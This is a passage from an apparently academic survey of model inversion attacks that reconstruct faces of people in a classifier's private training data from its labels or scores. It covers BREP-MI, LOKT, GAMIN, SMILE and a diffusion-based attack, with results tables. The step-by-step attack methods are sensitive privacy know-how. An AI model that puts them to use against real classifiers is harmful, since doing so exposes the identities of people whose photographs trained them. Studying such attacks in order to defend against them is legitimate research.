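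If there is a second boundary 3 to the right of the starting point, the class is a strip 4 wide, and z is exactly in the middle after six moves. At radius 2.6 the circle crosses both boundaries. The wrong labels on the two sides push z in opposite directions and cancel, so g is zero. After 1,000 rounds without progress, the attack stops and returns the middle of the strip.

That is the intended behaviour, but the middle of the strip may not be the middle of Anna's photographs. Suppose the horizontal axis measures some facial feature, and all of Anna's photographs lie within 0.5 of the starting point. Beth's average is 2 to the left, Carl's is 6 to the right, and the classifier has put each boundary halfway between neighbours. The attack then starts from a typical picture of Anna and moves 1 unit to the right, where she has no photographs. It exaggerates whatever distinguishes her from Beth,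 because Beth is the closer rival, much as a caricaturist would. People can recognise caricatures, so the result may still count as a success, but it is less clear that it is a typical picture of Anna.

### A guarantee about direction

Kahla and colleagues prove that the push is sound when the classifier is linear, in the sense that the margin changes at a constant rate as z moves. They compare the average push with the gradient of the margin, which is the direction in which the margin rises fastest. If θ is the angle between them, then

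cos θ ≥ 1 − O( m(z)² (d − 1)² / (δ² R² ‖∇m(z)‖²) ).

Here d is the number of dimensions, δ is a constant between 0 and 1, and O hides a fixed factor. For a linear margin, m(z)/‖∇m(z)‖ is simply the distance D from z to the boundary, so the formula reduces to

cos θ ≥ 1 − O( (d − 1)² D² / (δ² R²) ).

A cosine of 1 means that the two directions coincide, and the bound approaches 1 as the radius R becomes large compared with the distance. The proof sorts the directions on the sphere into three groups: those pointing well away from the boundary, where the target label is kept; those pointing well towards the boundary, where it is lost; and a band in between, where the proof does not determine the label and uses the worst case. This band narrows as R grows.

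The bound is very loose at the radii the attack uses. With 100 dimensions and the factor of 2 in the proof, the bound excludes no angle unless R exceeds about 99 times D. For a single flat boundary, symmetry gives a stronger result. Every direction has a mirror image, reflected about the line perpendicular to the boundary, that gets the same label. The sideways parts of each pair cancel, so the average push is exactly perpendicular to the boundary at any radius large enough to cross it.

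The push points in the right direction only on average, and each round's estimate is noisy because the attack draws only 32 directions. In 100 dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly parallel to any given flat boundary, and the sideways parts of 32 samples don't cancel well. Even when a quarter to a half of the labels differ from the target class, which is about the most informative mixture, a single push is roughly 70 degrees off the right direction. The attack still makes progress over many rounds, because the sideways errors vary randomly while the small parts pointing away from the boundary add up. Drawing more directions per round would improve the estimate but require more queries.

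Deep networks aren't linear, and neither are generators, so even a linear classifier would have a curved boundary in the space of latent codes. For this case Kahla and colleagues assume that the gradient can change only at a limited rate L, and derive

cos θ ≥ 1 − O( (m² + 4mLδ²R² + L²δ⁴R⁴)(d − 1)² / (δ²R²‖∇m‖²) ),

where m stands for m(z). After division by R², the m² term shrinks as the radius grows and the L² term increases. A small sphere barely reaches the boundary, and a large one takes in so much curvature that the labels describe some distant part of it. The best radius lies in between and is proportional to √(m/L). This is a good argument for enlarging the sphere gradually, since the best radius increases as z moves inwards and its margin rises.

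Kahla and colleagues' bound leaves an error proportional to m × L even at the best radius, and this error vanishes only if the boundary is flat or z lies on it. The bound therefore doesn't imply that the alignment becomes perfect at a certain radius, which they also state and call the point of inflection.

The two results justify the direction in which the attack moves, but they don't show that it ends at a useful point. For a single flat boundary it can't, because no point is farthest from the boundary. If the margin does have a smooth peak, the gradient there is zero, so the right-hand side of the bound breaks down at the point the attack is trying to reach. Neither result concerns faces, and whether a larger margin means a more typical image has to be tested experimentally.

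### How recognition changes with the radius

The most direct experiment follows the attack from one radius to the next. Kahla and colleagues attacked FaceNet64, a convolutional classifier trained on CelebA to recognize 1,000 people. They targeted 300 of those people, using a generator trained on other celebrities. Each time a code passed the test at some radius, they used an evaluator to check whether its image showed the right person. Rounds in the table are counted from the start of the attack.

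| Radius passed | Share of the 300 people (%) | Average rounds needed | Success among them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100 | 37 | 23.00 |
| 2.60 | 100 | 63 | 30.33 |
| 3.38 | 100 | 103 | 45.00 |
| 4.39 | 100 | 157 | 56.00 |
| 5.71 | 100 | 231 | 63.67 |
| 7.43 | 100 | 336 | 71.67 |
| 9.65 | 97.00 | 503 | 77.66 |
| 12.55 | 71.00 | 747 | 80.28 |
| 16.31 | 20.33 | 940 | 70.49 |
| 21.21 | 1.67 | 1,122 | 60.00 |
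| 27.57 | 0.67 | 694 | 50.00 |
| 35.84 | 0.33 | 877 | 0.00 |

The first six rows are the best evidence that moving away from the boundary improves likeness, because they all cover the same 300 people. The evaluator recognised 69 of them at radius 2 and 215 at radius 7.43. The target classifier labelled all of these images correctly, so a correct label alone was a poor guide to likeness.

The later rows are harder to interpret because fewer people remain. At radius 12.55 the evaluator recognised 171 of the 213 people remaining, and at 16.31 it recognised 43 of 61. At the earlier rate it would have recognised 49 of those 61, so the drop is about six people. The last three rows cover five people, two people and one person. Kahla and colleagues report the same pattern for every model and dataset they tried, which makes a real decline more likely than it would be from this table alone.

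Kahla and colleagues have given two explanations for the fall. In a March 2022 preprint, they attributed it to errors in the direction estimate, as their bound for curved boundaries would suggest. In the published version, they instead attribute it to overfitting to the target classifier. They argue that at large radii the attack picks up meaningless features that happen to suit this one network. They add that the radius usually stayed below 20 and that the loss kept decreasing as the radius grew, so they think the attack never reached the point at which the estimates get worse.

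The second explanation fits the evidence better. If bad directions were the problem, the search should have had trouble finding larger spheres that keep the target label. The codes in the bottom rows passed that test, but the evaluator did not assign them the target label. Han and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained their score-based agent for too long, which also points to a weakness in the target classifier rather than in one method of estimating directions.

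The generator may contribute too. If its input code consists of 100 numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, typical codes lie about 10 from the origin. Points on a sphere of radius 12.55 around such a code lie about 16 from the origin, well outside the range used in training. The generator may produce distorted images there, and the classifier still assigns each one a label. BREP-MI's update also doesn't keep the central code within the typical range, whereas MIRROR, the genetic search of An and colleagues, clips its codes to do so.

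The high dimension also means that the radius can overstate the distance to the boundary. Kahla and colleagues describe the output as the point farthest from the boundary, because it has the largest sphere that fits inside the class. But the test checks only 32 points, which cover very little of a sphere in 100 dimensions. A code only about 2.5 away from a flat boundary would pass at radius 12.55 roughly half the time, and the attack can try up to 1,000 times at each radius. Passing shows that most random changes of that size don't change the label, but the boundary may still be nearer than the radius.

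An attacker can't tell when the decline begins, since that would take real photographs of the target or an evaluator trained on them. This seems to matter little, because the attack reaches the largest radii for so few people. The complete attack succeeded for 75.67% of the 300 targets, close to the highest rate in the table. Against two other convolutional classifiers trained on CelebA, ResNet-152 and VGG16, it succeeded for 72.00% and 63.33%.

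### The opposite of an adversarial attack

Many of these techniques come from adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image so that a classifier gets it wrong. Several of these attacks need only labels, including a recent one in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026). Kahla and colleagues adapted their proof from an earlier one, HopSkipJump, which Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright published in 2020.

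HopSkipJump begins with an image that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the original photograph until it reaches the boundary. It then uses the classifier's labels for random nearby points to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, takes a step in that direction, and returns to the boundary at a place closer to the original. After many repetitions, the image looks almost the same as the photograph but still has the wrong label. HopSkipJump therefore ends at the boundary, while BREP-MI uses the boundary only to find the direction that leads away from it.

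This difference in aim makes BREP-MI's estimates harder than HopSkipJump's. On the boundary, the margin is zero and the error term for curved boundaries reduces to one that shrinks with R. HopSkipJump can therefore use a tiny sphere, at whose scale any smooth boundary is nearly flat, and about half of the points will fall on each side. Deep inside a class, every point on a tiny sphere gets the target label, so BREP-MI has to use a sphere large enough to reach the boundary, and the boundary's curvature then adds error to the estimate.

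Adversarial attacks also show that typical images can't be assumed to lie far from the decision boundary in pixel space. They succeed because ordinary, correctly classified photographs often lie so close to a boundary that changes too slight for a person to notice switch the label. A typical photograph of Anna may be near the boundary in pixel space and still be far from it in the generator's latent space, where a step changes the hair or the jaw instead of adding faint noise. The generator reduces the computation needed for the search, but the argument also depends on it, because distance from the boundary can measure typicality only in a space where most directions lead to other plausible faces.

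### People with two typical appearances

A class may not have a single centre. If a man has a full beard in half of his training photographs and is clean-shaven in the other half, his photographs form two clusters of latent codes, and the image BREP-MI returns depends on what lies between the clusters.

If the codes in between belong to other people, his class consists of two separate regions. The attack rejects any step that lands outside the class, and its steps are short, so it stays in the region where it began. The random start therefore determines which appearance the attack recovers. This may not be how the man usually looks, because the chance of starting in each region depends on how often the generator produces a face from it. A generator trained mostly on clean-shaven faces will tend to give a clean-shaven result.

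If the classifier also assigns his name to the codes between the two clusters, both clusters belong to one region, and the point farthest from the region's edges may lie between them. That point could produce a face with light stubble that matches none of his photographs. The evaluator might well assign his name to this face too, since it has also been trained to give both appearances the same label.

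To test whether the starting point matters, Kahla and colleagues ran the attack on the CelebA classifier with three different random seeds. Attack accuracy was 75.67%, 76.33% and 75.67%, and the example images were close to the real photographs each time. These results suggest that the success rate depends little on the starting point. They don't settle the question of the beard, because two runs that recovered different appearances of the same man would both count as successes.

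Liu and Zhu point out that recovering a class doesn't require preserving all the differences among a person's photographs. They found that BREP-MI succeeded least often on palmprints, even though, of the three kinds of image they tested, palmprints varied least within each class relative to the overall spread. They suspect that the generator covered palm lines poorly.

### People whom random faces never reach

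The attack can't begin until the classifier labels some generated face as the target, but that face doesn't have to look like the target. In a test on handwritten digits, Kahla and colleagues trained the generator only on the digits 5 to 9 and attacked a classifier of the digits 0 to 4. The starting image for 0 resembled a 6, and those for 2 and 3 looked like noise. The attack still succeeded on four of the five digits, including the 3.

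A starting image is easy to find when the classifier was trained on few people, because it must label every face, including a stranger's, as one of them. In the main experiments, the classifiers had between 50 and 1,000 classes, and the attack found a starting image for all 300 CelebA targets in the table. If the classifier assigns the target's label to one generated face in a thousand, the attacker needs to try about a thousand faces on average. If it assigns the label to only one in a million, finding a starting image could take far longer than the rest of the attack.

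Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, measured how evenly a classifier distributes generated faces among the people it recognises. They used two publicly available face generators and a ResNet-50 that recognises 8,631 people from the VGGFace2 dataset. The table gives the percentage of those people whose label the ResNet-50 never assigned to a generated face.

| Faces generated | Generator trained on CelebA | Generator trained on FFHQ |
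|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88.13 | 84.49 |
| 5,000 | 82.42 | 75.74 |
| 10,000 | 74.88 | 65.97 |
| 20,000 | 65.86 | 53.83 |

The 20,000 faces from the CelebA generator missed 65.86% of the 8,631 names, so BREP-MI could not have started for nearly 5,700 people. If each face had been equally likely to get any name, only about 10% of the names would have been missed. Only 9% of the names came up five times or more, and some came up far more often than average.

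Generating more faces provides starting images for more people, but slowly. After 40,000 faces, more than half of the people still had no starting image, and most of the new faces were still labeled with the names that had been common before. Li and colleagues suggest that the faces in CelebA combine features differently from those in VGGFace2, so the generator keeps producing faces from the same parts of the range. Using FFHQ, which has more varied faces, provided starting images for more people. A more powerful generator trained on the same photographs improved the results only minimally, so the choice of public photographs appears to matter more than the quality of the generator.

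An attacker may therefore be unable to start on one particular person but still have many others to choose from. Li and colleagues propose that label-only attacks in this setting aim to compromise as many people as possible with as few queries as possible. They call the people whose names come up most often "attack-sensitive". With 20,000 faces from each generator, 61 people were among the 300 most frequent names for both, compared with about 10 if the two lists were unrelated. Some people are thus easier to reach whichever public photographs the attacker uses, although most names on each list were specific to one generator.

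## Replacing the missing scores with estimates or a substitute model

BREP-MI uses labels to steer a search directly. An attacker can instead use labels to estimate the scores or to train a substitute model, which imitates the target classifier, and then run an attack that needs scores or gradients. The attacker can compute the substitute's scores and gradients without further queries.

### From an error rate to a score

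In *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (2022), Ye, Zhu and colleagues estimated the missing scores, three years before the same group's work with generated images. They assumed that a classifier is usually more confident about images far from its decision boundary. To measure that distance, they added random noise to images of a class and counted how often the classifier mislabeled them.

1. Collect images of the class, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and query the target classifier. Call the share of wrong labels μ.
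2. Convert μ into a distance, d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ gives the point on the standard bell curve that has a share μ of the curve to its left.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the collected images from images of other classes. Its score for an image x is h(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant.
4. In a linear classifier, an image at distance d from the boundary has w·x + b = d‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Substituting the distance from step 2 gives h = 1 / (1 + exp(σΦ⁻¹(μ)‖w‖)).
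5. Give h to the target class and divide 1 − h equally among the other classes.
6. Repeat this with different subsets of the images. Pair each estimated score vector with a random image from its subset, and train a decoder on the pairs, as Yang and colleagues did with real scores.

Suppose the classifier has ten classes, σ is 0.5, and 16% of the noisy images get a wrong label. Φ⁻¹(0.16) is about −0.99, so the distance is 0.50. If ‖w‖ is 3, the estimated score is 0.82, and the other nine classes get 0.02 each. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates and for a linear classifier with weights twice as large.

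| Wrong labels | Distance | Score if ‖w‖ = 3 | Score if ‖w‖ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 16% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 1.03 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Within each column, fewer errors mean a higher score, as intended. But the two columns give different scores, and the attacker can't use the target classifier's answers to tell which is right, because ‖w‖ comes from the attacker's own linear classifier. In the FaceScrub experiments, the attacker had about 20 photographs per person, each with thousands of pixels. A linear classifier can probably separate so few images perfectly, and ordinary training then keeps enlarging the weights for as long as it runs. The estimated score may therefore depend heavily on when the attacker stops training.

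The distance is approximate too. The formula in step 2 is exact for a flat boundary and otherwise gives only an upper limit. It also requires an error rate below one half, so the attacker has to keep the noise low enough. Because step 1 pools different photographs, the result describes the class as a whole and may not fit any photograph in it. For example, a picture with a 32% error rate and another with none produce the same 16% as two pictures with 16% each.

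This attack is boundary-based in the narrow sense that it estimates the distance to the boundary, whereas BREP-MI uses wrong labels to estimate which direction leads away from it.

### What the even split leaves out

Step 5 is crude because the scores of the classes that were not predicted hold most of the detail about an individual image. In the earlier example with five employees, the even split gives (0.80, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) for both of Anna's photographs, so the differences in pose and expression are lost. Ye and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing their decoder with three others. One received the true score vector, one the true top score with zeros elsewhere, and one a 1 for the predicted class with zeros elsewhere. The table gives the reconstruction errors, which can be compared only within a column.

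| Decoder input | MNIST digits | FaceScrub | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score vector | 0.841 | 0.179 | 0.301 | 0.383 |
| True top score, then zeros | 0.872 | 0.219 | 0.358 | 0.432 |
| Estimated top score, even split | 0.873 | 0.221 | 0.362 | 0.435 |
| 1, then zeros | 0.968 | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.502 |

The second and third rows are almost identical, so filling the gaps evenly works about as well as leaving them empty. That makes sense, because the decoder receives a class and one number in both cases. Ye and colleagues also tried giving higher scores to classes whose images looked more like the target's, but found no notable improvement. They measured similarity by the distance between one random picture from each class. The first row shows that the true losing scores do help, but they can't be read from a label.

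The last row is harder to explain. Ye and colleagues say that replacing the top score with 1 destroys much of the information in the vector. But their estimated score also contains little information about any individual photograph, since it describes a whole subset and the attack pairs it with a random member. A decoder that always receives the same vector for a class should learn to draw the class average, which is about the best either decoder could do. The difference may instead come from training, because the estimated vectors vary slightly from subset to subset. Ye and colleagues describe this variety as a form of data augmentation, which helps a network generalise.

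A more serious limitation is that the attacker needs photographs of the targets. Ye and colleagues imagine an attacker who has only profile views of someone and wants to know what the person looks like from the front. But an attacker with 20 labelled photographs of Anna could average them or train a generator on them without querying the classifier. When Ye and colleagues replaced the targets' photographs with CelebA pictures of strangers, the attack produced nearly the same average face for every FaceScrub identity. Adding noise to pictures can't produce a meaningful error rate for Anna if none of them shows her. The decoder with true score vectors still gave reasonable reconstructions in that test, so the estimated scores caused the failure.

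### An early substitute trained on scores

Training a substitute avoids estimating scores one at a time. *GAMIN* (Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther, 2019) takes this approach with score access and no public photographs. For each target class, the attacker trains a substitute and an image generator together. In each round, the attacker queries the target classifier with noise images and generated images, and trains the substitute to reproduce the scores. The attacker then holds the substitute fixed and uses its gradients to adjust the generator, so that the substitute assigns the generated images to the intended class. An adjustable weight sets how much the substitute learns from noise images relative to generated ones.

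The attack converged after an average of 320,000 queries per class. Its outputs are noisy, so for each class Aïvodji and colleagues generated 1,000 images, filtered out the high frequencies and combined them into one picture. They then asked 13 people which handwritten digit each picture showed. Fidelity in the table is 1 minus the average difference between the substitute's scores and the target's.

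| Target classifier | Fidelity | Outputs the substitute assigned to the intended digit (%) | Correct human answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 0.91 | 98 | 55.3 |
| Simpler fully connected network | 0.73 | 100 | 49.2 |
| Deeper fully connected network | 0.71 | 100 | 28.4 |
| Simpler convolutional network | 0.83 | 74 | 26.9 |
| Deeper convolutional network | 0.56 | 100 | 20.7 |

The substitute accepted nearly all the generated images, including many that people couldn't read. Fidelity was also a poor predictor of whether people could recognise the images. Against the simpler fully connected network, the substitutes for the digits 1 and 3 had almost the same fidelity, 0.75 and 0.74, but people recognised the 1 only 15% of the time and the 3 every time. Aïvodji and colleagues measured fidelity on random noise, which shows little about how well the substitute imitates the target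 on images that look like digits. The generator also had no public images from which to learn what digits look like, so it could produce patterns that the substitute accepted but people couldn't recognise.

GAMIN is a score-based attack, even though Aïvodji and colleagues describe the substitute as learning the target's decision boundaries. It shows that a substitute can be wrong on exactly the inputs where the attack relies on it. A label-only attacker has less information to train the substitute with, so must choose the training images more carefully.

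### Why labelled public photographs are not enough

A simple way to train a substitute from labels is to submit public photographs to the target classifier and use its answers as the training labels. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* before introducing their own attack, LOKT. The method suffers because the classifier assigns labels unevenly across the public photographs, which is also what leaves BREP-MI without starting images. If only three of 30,000 public faces look enough like Anna to get her label, the substitute has three examples to learn her face from. Flipping or cropping them produces more pictures of the same three strangers, but no new facial features.

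The LOKT paper compared several ways of training a substitute for FaceNet64, the CelebA classifier that Kahla and colleagues attacked, by running KEDMI, a gradient-based inversion attack, on each substitute. Training the substitute on labelled public photographs gave an attack accuracy of 5.87%, and adding altered copies to even out the classes raised it to 9.60%. Training an ordinary label-conditioned generator on the same two sets gave 6.47% and 7.87%. LOKT's own method gave 42.07%.

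LOKT gets its labelled examples from a generator that draws faces on request. The generator G takes a latent code z and a name y, and its image is supposed to show a face that the target classifier will label y. A second network judges whether images look real and also has a classifier C, which learns the target's labels. The three parts learn together:

1. Choose random latent codes and names, and let G draw a face for each pair.
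2. Query the target classifier with the faces. Call the returned label ỹ, which may differ from the requested name y.
3. Train the second network to tell the generated faces from public photographs, and train C to predict ỹ.
4. Adjust G so that its faces look real and C assigns them the requested names. Then repeat.

LOKT differs from ordinary conditional generators mainly in step 3, where it trains C on ỹ instead of y. Suppose the generator is given the label Anna (y) and the target classifier labels the resulting face Beth (ỹ). LOKT trains C to label this face Beth, whereas using y would train it to label the face Anna. C's gradients can then be used to adjust the generator so that the next face it produces for Anna looks less like Beth. The target classifier can't provide these gradients because it returns only labels.

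The requested and returned names hardly ever matched during the first 5,000 training rounds, but matched increasingly often after that. The attacker can then request as many examples of a rare class as of a common one. The generator still learns from public photographs what a realistic face looks like, but the attacker never submits those photographs to the target classifier.

The process still needs at least one face with each name to start. If the target classifier never labels a generated face "Anna", C learns only that none of those faces is Anna and has no example of what she looks like. Li and colleagues raise this objection for classifiers with thousands of identities. LOKT's experiments used classifiers with 50, 200 and 1,000 identities.

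### Following the substitute's gradients

Once training is complete, the attacker can use C and the network it belongs to as the substitute. Nguyen and colleagues got better results by generating about 500 new faces per class, having the target classifier label them, and training a separate substitute on the labeled faces. This substitute was either one DenseNet-161, which is a convolutional classifier, or a group of three DenseNets. The attacker then searches the latent codes as in the score-based attacks, but uses the substitute's score instead of the target's. The search follows the substitute's gradients for 600 steps without querying the target classifier. The main experiments used PLG-MI for this search, an attack designed for use with the target classifier's weights. The table gives attack accuracy in percent. In the last column, PLG-MI had full access to the target classifier, which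 shows what an attacker with its gradients could achieve. The first three rows use different classifiers trained on CelebA, and the rest use FaceNet64.

| Private data (classifier) | Public photographs | BREP-MI | LOKT, using C | LOKT, three DenseNets | PLG-MI on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (FaceNet64) | CelebA | 73.93 | 81.00 | 93.93 | 99.00 |
| CelebA (ResNet-152) | CelebA | 71.47 | 72.07 | 92.13 | 100.00 |
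| CelebA (VGG16) | CelebA | 57.40 | 71.33 | 87.27 | 97.00 |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 43.00 | 43.27 | 62.07 | 95.00 |
| FaceScrub | FaceScrub | 40.20 | 45.70 | 58.60 | 92.50 |
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | 37.30 | 44.50 | 53.70 | 89.10 |
| PubFig83 | PubFig83 | 55.60 | 74.80 | 80.00 | 99.60 |
| PubFig83 | FFHQ | 72.80 | 85.60 | 94.40 | 100.00 |

With three DenseNets, LOKT beat BREP-MI by 16 to 30 points. The difference doesn't depend on a better generator design, because LOKT still reached 93.20% on the first row when Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt its generator with BREP-MI's architecture. They also repeated the process from scratch three times, and LOKT averaged 93.11% against 74.87% for BREP-MI. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who saw five real photographs of a person chose LOKT's image over BREP-MI's 64.3% of the time, which supports the ranking.

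However, the choice of search method matters a great deal. Against FaceNet64, the same three DenseNets gave 93.93% with PLG-MI and 69.00% with KEDMI. PLG-MI can use the conditional generator, so its search starts among faces generated for the target identity, while KEDMI has to find that region itself. LOKT's conditional generator therefore helps the attack both by producing balanced training data and by narrowing the later search.

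The gap between LOKT and full access is 5 points in the first row, but it grows to 33 when the public photographs come from FFHQ. In that setting, the generator's faces also received the requested names less often during training. When the public faces differ more from the private ones, the substitute evidently gets fewer useful examples of the people it has to learn to recognize.

### Can labels teach a substitute to rank images?

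LOKT searches using the substitute's scores, but the substitute was trained without the target classifier's confidence scores. The attack can work only if the substitute still gives an excellent likeness of Anna a higher score than a face that the target classifier barely labels as her.

Nguyen and colleagues claim that images with a high score from the substitute are likely to have a high score from the target. They tested this on a million generated images, half of which they had used to train the substitute. For the test they used the target's scores, which an attacker couldn't see. Among the images that the substitute scored above 0.9, most had high target scores and few had low ones.

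They draw on a finding by Devansh Arpit and colleagues that networks learn simple, general patterns before they fit unusual examples, and explain that the target classifier and the substitute give high scores to the same faces because those faces are easy for both. For each person, they used a separate face-recognition model to find the centre of the generated faces, then called the closest 70% easy and the remaining 30% hard. The target tended to give the easy faces high scores and the hard ones low scores. As the substitute trained, its scores rose faster for the easy faces, and many of the hard ones never reached a high score.

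This is plausible, but something about the training images must matter too. The substitute trained on labelled public photographs was also a neural network learning from labels, so it should also have learned easy faces first, yet its attack accuracy was 5.87%. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a published method for copying a classifier from its labels. A DenseNet-161 trained that way gave 67.13%, compared with 92.80% for one trained on LOKT's faces.

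Part of the answer may be that many labels together contain information about confidence. Suppose the generator produces 100 similar faces somewhere between Anna and Beth, and the target classifier labels 60 of them Anna and 40 Beth. A substitute that doesn't memorise every face will do best by giving Anna a score of about 0.6. For faces well inside Anna's region, all the similar faces are labelled Anna, so her score approaches 1. The substitute's score needn't match the target's, which might be close to 1 for one face and close to 0 for its neighbour, but it still ranks faces near the boundary below those farther inside. This would also explain why LOKT needs plenty of generated faces for every person, since three examples of Anna are too few to show where her region ends.

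On this account, LOKT is boundary-based in much the same way as BREP-MI. Both treat a face as a good example of Anna if similar faces also get her label. BREP-MI checks the labels around one latent code at a time and discards them after each step, while LOKT uses the labels it collects to train a network that can evaluate any face.

The million-image test is also a less demanding test of the substitute than the attack is. It used randomly generated faces, while the attack searches for the faces with the highest substitute scores. If the substitute scores a few strange faces too highly, a gradient search is more likely to find them than random sampling is. Using three substitutes makes this less likely, since a face has to score too highly on all of them, which may be why three substitutes usually gave better results than a single DenseNet. Because the attack produced the finished images,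 the evaluator's results on them are better evidence than the million-image test. They suggest that the substitute's ranking is good enough for most people in the CelebA tests, though not that it matches the target's ranking in detail.

### Generating the face without a search

A generator that can produce a person's face from their name may make the search unnecessary. In *Unstoppable Attack*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024; not the group behind CG-MI) submit public photographs to the target classifier and train a diffusion model on the photographs and the returned labels. During training, the model receives a noisy photograph and its label, and learns to predict the noise. To recover Anna's face, the attacker gives the model pure noise and the label "Anna", and the model removes the noise step by step.

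The model also learns to work without a label, because training withholds the label 10% of the time. Comparing its predictions with and without the name shows what the name contributes, and the attack exaggerates that contribution:

ε̃ = ε_name + ω(ε_name − ε_none).

Here ε_name and ε_none are the noise predictions with and without the name, and ω sets the strength of the exaggeration. Raising ω from 1 to 8 increased attack accuracy on FaceScrub from 33.89% to 57.92%, but made the images less similar to the real photographs on a measure designed to approximate human judgement. Liu and colleagues chose ω = 4.

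The attack then generates several candidates, randomly crops and flips each one, and queries the target classifier with the altered copies. It keeps the candidates whose copies get the target label most often. This filter is the most clearly boundary-based part of the method, since it selects images whose label stays the same after small changes, much as BREP-MI does. Otherwise, the attack uses the boundary only to sort public photographs into classes.

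With CelebA as the public set and no shared identities, the evaluator assigned 56.13% of the selected images to the right one of 530 FaceScrub identities. Adding photographs of 296 of those people to the public set didn't help; accuracy was 54.15%. This is better evidence than the estimated-score method provides that an attack can work from photographs of strangers. Accuracy rose to 68.18% for people whose label the classifier had given to more than 750 public photographs, about twice the average number. It also rose with a better target classifier, reaching 74.8% against a ResNet-152. The ResNet-152 probably labels the public photographs more consistently, which helps the diffusion model learn what each person looks like.

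A surprising share of the result comes from a brightness adjustment. Liu and colleagues raise every pixel value to the power 2.3 because the uncorrected images looked wrong to them. Without this step, attack accuracy was 38.32%, or 18 points lower. The adjustment changes tone and contrast but not the shape of a nose or the distance between the eyes, so the gain suggests that the evaluator is sensitive to properties that have little to do with identity. Human judges would have been especially useful here.

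The paper's comparisons don't show whether skipping the search is better. PLG-MI reached 56.19% in the same test, but Liu and colleagues used it only to generate and select candidates, without the gradient search that LOKT uses. They didn't compare their method with BREP-MI or LOKT. Their method also again relies on labelling public photographs, so it has the same shortage of examples for people whom few strangers resemble. LOKT's generator may fill such gaps by producing new faces, but the diffusion model is trained only once, on a fixed set of photographs.

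### Working with very few examples

When a classifier covers thousands of identities and the query budget is small, most identities will have no examples. SMILE, Li and colleagues' attack, is therefore designed to learn from a few labelled or scored faces instead of generating enough to cover every identity. It starts from a face-recognition network trained on other people and retrains only the last two layers. The network already extracts facial features, so the retraining only has to match those features to the target classifier's identities. When Li and colleagues retrained every layer on 2,500 faces, the substitute recognised only 0.42% of real photographs from VGGFace2, compared with 2.58% when they retrained just the final classifier layer.

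With score access, SMILE makes three further changes. It trains three versions of the final layers and averages their answers, with a penalty if they become too similar. It trains them on the target's top label as well as its full score vector. It also gives faces from rare classes more weight, using

weight = (1 − β) / (1 − β^(n+1)), with β = 0.9,

where n is the number of times a name appears among the ten highest scores for any face. A face whose top name appears only once in all those lists gets a weight of 0.53, and one whose name appears 50 times gets 0.10. Counting the top ten is useful because 2,500 faces provide only 2,500 first places but 25,000 places in the top ten. Someone who never comes first may come fourth quite often, and the scores show which faces come closest.

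Together these changes raised the substitute's accuracy from 2.58% to 8.91%. That is still very low for a copy of a classifier that recognises nearly everyone, but SMILE uses the substitute only to find a starting point. A gradient search on the substitute produces a face for the chosen person, and a second, gradient-free search improves it using the target classifier's real scores. The second search clips style vectors as MIRROR does, but within a wider range, so it can change the face more.

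Li and colleagues targeted 49 people in a ResNet-50 trained on VGGFace2. Each substitute model started from either Inception or EfficientNet. The table gives attack accuracy in percent.

| Generator trained on | MIRROR | RLB-MI | SMILE, Inception | SMILE, EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 24.49 | 42.86 | 44.22 | 39.46 |
| FFHQ | 44.90 | 63.27 | 68.71 | 74.15 |

SMILE used far fewer queries than RLB-MI, yet did about as well with the CelebA generator and somewhat better with the FFHQ one. As with GAMIN, a more accurate substitute didn't always give a better attack. With FFHQ, the Inception substitute recognised 20.45% of real photographs and the EfficientNet one only 7.01%, but the attack using EfficientNet succeeded on about three more of the 49 people.

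This version of SMILE is score-based. In the label-only version, the substitute has to learn the boundary from labels, as in LOKT. The attacker loses both the runners-up and the second search, so the attack ends with the gradient search on the substitute. Li and colleagues aim this version only at the "attack-sensitive" people described earlier, who are fairly easy to identify early. After 2,500 faces from the CelebA generator, the classifier had named only about 1,000 people, but the list of the 2,000 most frequent names already shared half its members with the list after 40,000 faces.

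With 2,500 labels from the same ResNet-50, the label-only attack succeeded on 22.45% of its targets with the Inception substitute and 16.33% with EfficientNet, or 11 and 8 people if it again had 49 targets. With 20,000 labels, both substitutes reached 24.49%. Against an Inception classifier, with FFHQ faces and 20,000 labels, the rates were 55.10% and 44.90%. These rates apply only to the people who were easiest to reach. The score-based version did not select its targets that way, and with the CelebA generator it still succeeded about twice as often as the label-only version against the ResNet-50. However, it also made additional queries for each person.

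## Which image features each attack recovers

A recovered face usually looks complete, with hair, skin, lighting and a background, but the target classifier's outputs determine only part of it. The generator or decoder fills in the rest using what it learned from public images. The table shows which features of the private photographs each type of attack can recover.

| Feature | Search using scores | Decoder given one photograph's scores | Search using labels |
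|---|---|---|---|
| Identity cues, such as the shape of the face | Often | Sometimes, but without a measured rate | Often, though usually for fewer people |
| Coarse attributes, such as hair or glasses | If most photographs of the person share them | Yes | If most photographs of the person share them |
| Fine texture, such as palm lines | Depends heavily on the kind of image | Little | Depends heavily on the kind of image |
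| Pose and background of one photograph | No | Pose and general background, given enough scores | No |

The evidence on identity comes mostly from evaluators. In most tests of search attacks, they identify the right person for between a quarter and nine-tenths of the targets. Decoders do much worse when the target is a person rather than a particular photograph. When Kahla and colleagues tested LB-MI, the decoder of Yang and colleagues, on this task, its attack accuracy was between 0.3% and 2% on three sets of faces from the same datasets. Han and colleagues got between 0% and 11%. Neither paper mentions truncating the training vectors, which Yang and colleagues recommend for this task, so both may understate the decoder's accuracy.

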